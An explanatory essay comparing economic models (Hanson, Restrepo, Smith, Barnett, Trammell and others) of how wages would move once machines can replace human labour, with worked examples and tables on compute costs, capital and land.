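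Human subsistence is pay that just covers a person's food, shelter and other necessities. Machine subsistence is the cost of keeping a machine worker running, mainly its hardware and electricity. Suppose a person needs at least $5,000 a year to live, and hardware that can do the same job costs $15,000 a year. Competition from machines then pushes the person's pay down towards $15,000. If the hardware's cost halves every two years, pay falls below human subsistence in a little over three years, although the price of machine work still covers the cost of running the machine. A reservation wage or a mark-up for training may keep that price somewhat above the cost of the hardware, but neither depends on what a person needs to live.

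### Why Hanson's wage falls

Hanson derives the fall in wages from what a computer has to earn to be worth buying. The buyer gives up interest on the money, and the computer loses value as newer ones get cheaper. Its yearly earnings must cover both:

earnings = (I + p) × P

Here I is the interest rate, P is the price of the computer, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall, again about 35 percent a year because they halve every two years. If the interest rate is 15 percent, a $30,000 computer has to earn about $15,000 a year.

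In Hanson's simplest model, machine workers cost the same as ordinary computers, so investors keep adding them until one more earns only $15,000. A person does the same work as one machine worker, so no employer will pay the person more, and the wage is also $15,000. Two years later, the computer's price has fallen to $15,000 and the wage to $7,500. Only a very rapid rise in interest rates could prevent this fall in wages, and Hanson holds interest rates constant.

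Before machine workers arrive, wages in the model rise with output per person, by about 2.8 percent a year with Hanson's numbers. Afterwards, wages fall by 29 percent a year even though output grows faster than before, because the number of machine workers grows faster than output.

Low wages need not make people poor, because income per person can rise quickly if people keep a constant share of the capital. In the variation where people choose their hours, they value consumption, leisure and work itself. Once wages are negligible beside their income from property, their hours depend only on how much they like work compared with leisure. Someone who gives work a third as much weight as leisure would spend a quarter of their available time working.

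Hanson allows an exception for jobs that only people can do, for example because customers might see some status in being served by a real human. If such jobs keep a constant share of spending, wages rise with output per person. In his example, the exponent on human labour falls from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero, which makes the economy double every 27 months instead of every 18. Wages would then double about every 28 months, but from a low starting point. If the exponent fell all at once, wages would drop by four-fifths and take about five and a half years to recover.

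The version with many types of job allows another way for wages to avoid falling. In it, the wage equals the earnings of a unit of computing times the human advantage in the border job. While computer prices halve every two years, wages hold steady only if that advantage doubles every two years as machines move on to harder jobs. This can continue indefinitely only if the advantage has no upper limit.

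*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity and reaches a similar conclusion. Wages may rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, but they collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it. They can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment in other capital.

### Restrepo's compute-equivalent wage

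Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also links pay to the computing that could replace a person, but wages in his model need not fall. People and compute add together within each kind of work, as they do in Hanson's border model:

work done = human labour + compute / c

Here c is the compute needed to do one person's work. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute. He assumes that compute then grows without limit, and that doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output.

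Even a finite c may be too large for automating a job to be worthwhile. For physical work, Restrepo counts energy together with compute. He thinks enough compute could make up even for a missing human touch, and gives the example of an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is always available. In *Discussion*, a published response to the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this works for sport, where human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. If no amount of compute can replace an athlete, Restrepo's cap on wages does not apply to athletes, who are then in the same position as Hanson's human-only workers.

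Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it. Producing food and energy, advancing science and defending a country are likely examples. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount of that work and the value of one more unit of it stay bounded. Possible examples are crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and, Restrepo suggests, academic economics.

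Machines eventually enter every kind of bottleneck work. If people alone did one of these jobs, their limited numbers would hold back the whole economy, and the value of the job would rise until using compute for it paid off. Supplementary work may stay with people indefinitely. If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = v × (Q + human compute)

Q is the economy's compute, and v is the extra output from one more unit of it. Human compute is the amount of compute needed to replace everyone's work. Labour and compute are added together here, whereas in many growth models they multiply each other's contribution.

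A person's wage is then v, the output added by one more unit of compute, times the compute needed to replace them in the most compute-intensive job they can do. Suppose someone can keep accounts, which would take a machine one unit of compute, or repair roofs, which would take five. They free more compute by repairing roofs, so if a unit of compute adds $10,000 a year to output, they earn $50,000 a year.

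This compute-equivalent wage is also the most that supplementary work can pay. If replacing a judge takes 20 units of compute, no judge can earn more than $200,000, because above that a court would switch to a machine. Judges may earn much less if many people can do the job, and in that case nobody automates it because judges cost less than the compute.

Wages stay positive because compute is scarce and a person's work frees some of it for other uses. Labour's share of income still goes to zero, because total compute grows without limit while the amount that human work can free does not. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second. He puts today's total at 10^21 and the equivalent of one person's work at 10^15 to 10^18. Even at the low end, the work of eight billion people equals about 8,000 times today's compute. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate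 that the world's hardware could have run 100 million machine workers in 2023, which lowers the ratio to 80. On either estimate, the invention of AGI would not make labour's share negligible until much more hardware existed.

Uneven automation could delay the fall further. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical work needs far more compute than office work. In its example, labour's share stays near one-half for a long time after machines take over office work, and reaches zero only by the hundredth year.

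Wages in this basic model stop growing once the transition is over, but they keep growing if compute also does scientific research. If research gets harder as technology improves, with an exponent β, then technology grows at 1/β times the growth rate of compute. For example, if β is 3 and compute grows by 30 percent a year, technology improves by 10 percent a year and output grows by 40 percent. Restrepo emphasises the effect on output, but his equations also imply that wages rise by 10 percent a year, because better technology raises what each unit of compute, and so each person, can produce. Labour's share still halves about every two years.

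### Whether workers gain on average

Restrepo argues that average wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI. Suppose 1,000 typical workers used to earn $40,000 a year each, and would now earn $30,000 in competition with machines. They could move to a zone without AGI and work as before, producing $40 million a year. The rest of the economy would lose the $30 million they had been adding, so total output would rise by $10 million. A competitive economy already maximises output, so no such gain can remain, and the average wage cannot be below $40,000.

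The argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, as Restrepo acknowledges. If the zone needs land, it has to outbid the AGI economy for it. Restrepo replies that the sum of wages and rents would still rise, but this does not help workers who own no land. Tools cause a similar problem even though people can make more of them, since the zone would have to pay investors as much as they could earn by investing in machine workers.

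Thompson and colleagues consider the gain to workers "much less assured" because Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute, while people already work in a partly automated one. They also cite historical evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert tasks in a job.

Average wages can rise while many workers lose income, especially during the transition. If a shortage of compute limits automation, total wages rise smoothly and each group of workers moves gradually from one task to the next, with temporary pay cuts on the way. Pay can change overnight if the limit is missing software. Roofers' pay, for example, might fall from $80,000 to $50,000 as soon as a machine can repair a roof.

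Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, possibly a slow one. They cite an estimate that, for tasks computer-vision systems can already do, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Comparative advantage

Optimists about wages often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that trading partners gain when each specializes in what it does best relative to its other options. Noah Smith makes this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay that he republished with clarifications in 2026. In his example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value per hour in medicine or $2,000 in engineering, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the compute for medicine would sacrifice $1,000 an hour, so the human keeps the job despite producing a fifth as much.

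The engineering is worth $2,000 only while compute is scarce. As more compute goes into engineering, the value of the next project falls, and once it reaches $1,000, using compute for medicine makes sense too. The human doctor does a fifth as much as the machine, so she earns a fifth of the price of the compute, or $200. If that price later falls to $100, she earns $20. Comparative advantage explains why someone would still hire her, but at a wage set by the price of compute.

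Restrepo rejects the idea that people and AI would each specialise. If AI did all the farming and people did all the building, more compute would produce more food but no more houses, so the economy would do better to put some compute into building. He points out that trade theory does not require both countries to specialise. If one country is large enough, as the AI economy would be, it makes both goods and its costs set their relative prices.

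Smith answers this kind of objection by arguing that compute becomes more valuable as AI makes society richer, because people have more to spend on its best uses. But in Restrepo's basic model, when compute is the limiting factor, the value of each unit falls during the transition and then levels off. It would keep rising only if technology improved, so lasting wage growth would have to come from research rather than from comparative advantage alone.

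Smith's case for good pay depends on AI having some limit that people do not share, so he does not claim that good pay is guaranteed. Chips may be such a limit, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. Horses also had a comparative advantage, but they competed with cars for city land and for people's time, and lost. In the 2026 version, Smith therefore reads the essay as an argument for laws that stop data centres from using too much of the energy and land people need.

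### When other inputs fall behind

The same increase in compute can produce either Restrepo's constant wage or Hanson's falling one. Suppose human work is worth 10 units of compute, and machines' supply doubles from 100 units to 200. If output is the sum of compute and human work, the wage does not change, and labour's share of income falls from 9 percent (10 of 110 units) to 5 percent (10 of 210).

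Suppose the same work now needs buildings and equipment, with an exponent of 0.7 on labour and 0.3 on other capital. If the other capital stays fixed, each worker has less of it, and the wage falls by about 18 percent. The table compares this case with others. In the last row, land has an exponent of 0.1 and capital 0.2.

| Other inputs | Output | Wage | Human workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
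| None needed | Up 91% | Unchanged | 9% to 5% |
| Capital stays fixed | Up 57% | Down 18% | 6% to 3% |
| Capital grows by 91%, as fast as labour | Up 91% | Unchanged | 6% to 3% |
| Capital triples | Up 119% | Up 15% | 6% to 3% |
| Capital grows by 91%, land stays fixed | Up 79% | Down 6% | 6% to 3% |

Human workers' share falls in every row, so it is a poor guide to wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) makes this point about the United States, where labour's share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. It proves that with constant returns the highest possible wage depends only on capital per worker, and estimates that further automation would raise average wages, though perhaps not in every sector.

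Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) adds machines to human labour, as Hanson does. Korinek expects the value of labour to fall as machines accumulate, and proposes giving workers a small part of the growing output. But in his formula, with constant returns, more machines lower the wage only if they grow faster than other capital.

### Barnett on wages below human subsistence

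Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, thinks other inputs will probably fall behind eventually. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years.

In the short run, machine workers may multiply faster than the things they work with. The world's compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railway network would require a huge amount of planning. Barnett does not rely on this difference, because AI could also speed up construction and research. As long as there is still much to invent, more machine workers mean more innovation, which may raise wages for many years.

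He argues that innovation must end in the long run. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, investment can still add machine workers and capital but not land or energy, so wages fall. In a purely human economy, they stop falling at human subsistence, because hungry workers die and labour becomes scarce again. If machines can do every job, wages can fall to the energy cost of a machine worker, which could be much lower.

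Land would have to become very scarce for falling wages alone to take workers below subsistence. With an exponent of 0.1 on land and no better technology, labour and capital must grow a thousandfold to cut wages in half. Land rents would meanwhile rise about 500-fold. If the land that feeds one person rents for $100 a year today, it would then rent for $50,000, while a wage of $40,000 would fall to $20,000. Wages could therefore drop below human subsistence mainly because food became so expensive. Barnett describes a similar scenario, in which computers outbid farms for land. Farming methods that use much less land would delay it.

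If labour and capital grew by 30 percent a year, a thousandfold increase would take about 26 years. In this model, wages could therefore fall below human subsistence within a century. Barnett's probabilities also reflect his guesses about regulation, distrust of AI in management and a lasting preference for human workers, so they cannot be derived from the model alone.

Some of Barnett's critics reply that AI is equipment, and that equipment has raised wages for two centuries. Machines replaced weavers and lamplighters, but they also made goods cheaper, created new industries and still needed people to run them. On this view, people will move up to supervise AI as it takes over tasks one by one. The reply is persuasive for the years when machines still need supervisors, but Barnett's argument starts when machines can also do the supervising and fill any new jobs.

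Critics also find it absurd to worry about wages in a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology, since everyone in it should be rich. Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people could live on investments, government support or charity. The disagreement is about whether everyone would have such an income. Even in a rich economy, someone with no property and no claim on the state would starve if their wage did not cover food.

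### Why theory alone does not settle the direction

Philip Trammell wrote a more neutral analysis two weeks after Barnett's article. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, notes that almost any economic model agrees that full automation greatly raises output and greatly lowers labour's share of it. Wages depend on both, so they can rise or fall. If technology improves all kinds of capital equally, the outcome depends on two properties of the economy:

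| Returns to all inputs together | Capital replaces labour easily but imperfectly | Capital replaces labour perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Unclear |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Hanson's growth model assumes diminishing returns and machines that replace people perfectly, which puts it in the one case where wages certainly fall. Barnett's long-run scenario also fits this case, and he commented under Trammell's post that the conditions were almost exactly his own. Restrepo's basic model also assumes perfect replacement, but with constant returns.

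Even slightly imperfect substitution can matter a great deal. Suppose output is (√K + √L)², where K is capital, including robots, and L is human labour. Here capital can produce without people, but each still makes the other more productive. With one worker and 100 units of capital, the wage is 11 and labour's share is 9 percent. With 400 units of capital, labour's share falls to 5 percent, the same fall as in the compute example, but the wage rises to 21.

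However, constant returns do not guarantee such a result if some kinds of capital improve faster than others. Investors can put money into data centres and robots that work alone, or into tools that help people work. If the technology for data centres and robots improves much faster, investors move capital away from human workers until only their most essential tools are worth paying for, and wages can fall towards zero. Trammell takes no position on how likely falling wages are, but said in the discussion that this shift might make him more pessimistic than Barnett. An average wage also hides differences between groups, since a few people with skills that complement machines may gain while almost everyone else loses.

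Estimates of where wages would settle are no more reliable. Korinek and Suh calculated that wages would stagnate at a low level if capital became a perfect substitute for labour. According to Trammell, this result depends on which parameter of the production function they held fixed, and he says he confirmed with Korinek that nothing in particular justifies their choice.

### The cost of reproducing a worker

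If investors can add machine workers that replace people perfectly, all these models obey one relation:

wage = cost of a machine worker × yearly earnings per dollar invested in one

How cheaper machine workers affect pay depends on the second factor. In the table, a machine worker initially costs $30,000 and earns $15,000 a year, and its cost then halves. The middle row uses Erdil and Besiroglu's constant-returns model, where other capital has an exponent of 0.3.

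| Model | Earnings per dollar after the cost halves | Wage after the cost halves |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson: investors accept a fixed return | 50 cents | $7,500 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu: machine workers also need equipment | 81 cents | $12,200 |
| Restrepo: output needs only compute and labour | $1 | $15,000 |

In Hanson's model, investors add machine workers as they get cheaper, until diminishing returns bring earnings per dollar back to 50 cents and wages have fallen by the whole saving. In Restrepo's, adding compute does not reduce what each unit can produce, so owners keep the saving. He takes the growth of compute as given and does not model investment. If chips kept getting cheaper and nothing else changed, the return on buying them would rise without limit, which seems unlikely to last. The middle case is more plausible for an economy that still needs buildings and equipment. Trammell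 adds that wages in such an economy need not fall if equipment gets cheaper as fast as robots do.

The speed of any fall also depends on hardware. Thompson and colleagues report that the price of a given amount of microprocessor performance fell by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips have improved much faster than 8 percent a year. If their improvement slowed to that rate, Hanson's wage would take more than eight years to halve instead of two.

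By this comparison's test, the link between pay and the cost of reproducing a worker carried over. Hanson tied wages to the price of a computer, and Restrepo ties them to the value of the compute that would replace a person. Restrepo does not cite Hanson, although one of his sources for the brain's computing power is a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The general prediction that wages fall to subsistence did not carry over. Wages still fall that far if machines replace people perfectly and some essential input cannot keep up, but subsistence then means the cost of sustaining a machine. With constant returns or continued research, the later models allow wages to hold steady or rise.

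Pay tied to the price of compute would also rise and fall with it. Earlier in 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the rent for an H100 had risen by 40 percent. In late November, The Information described a fall in rental rates. A worker whose pay followed the rent of an H100 would have had a large raise and then a pay cut within the year for the same job.
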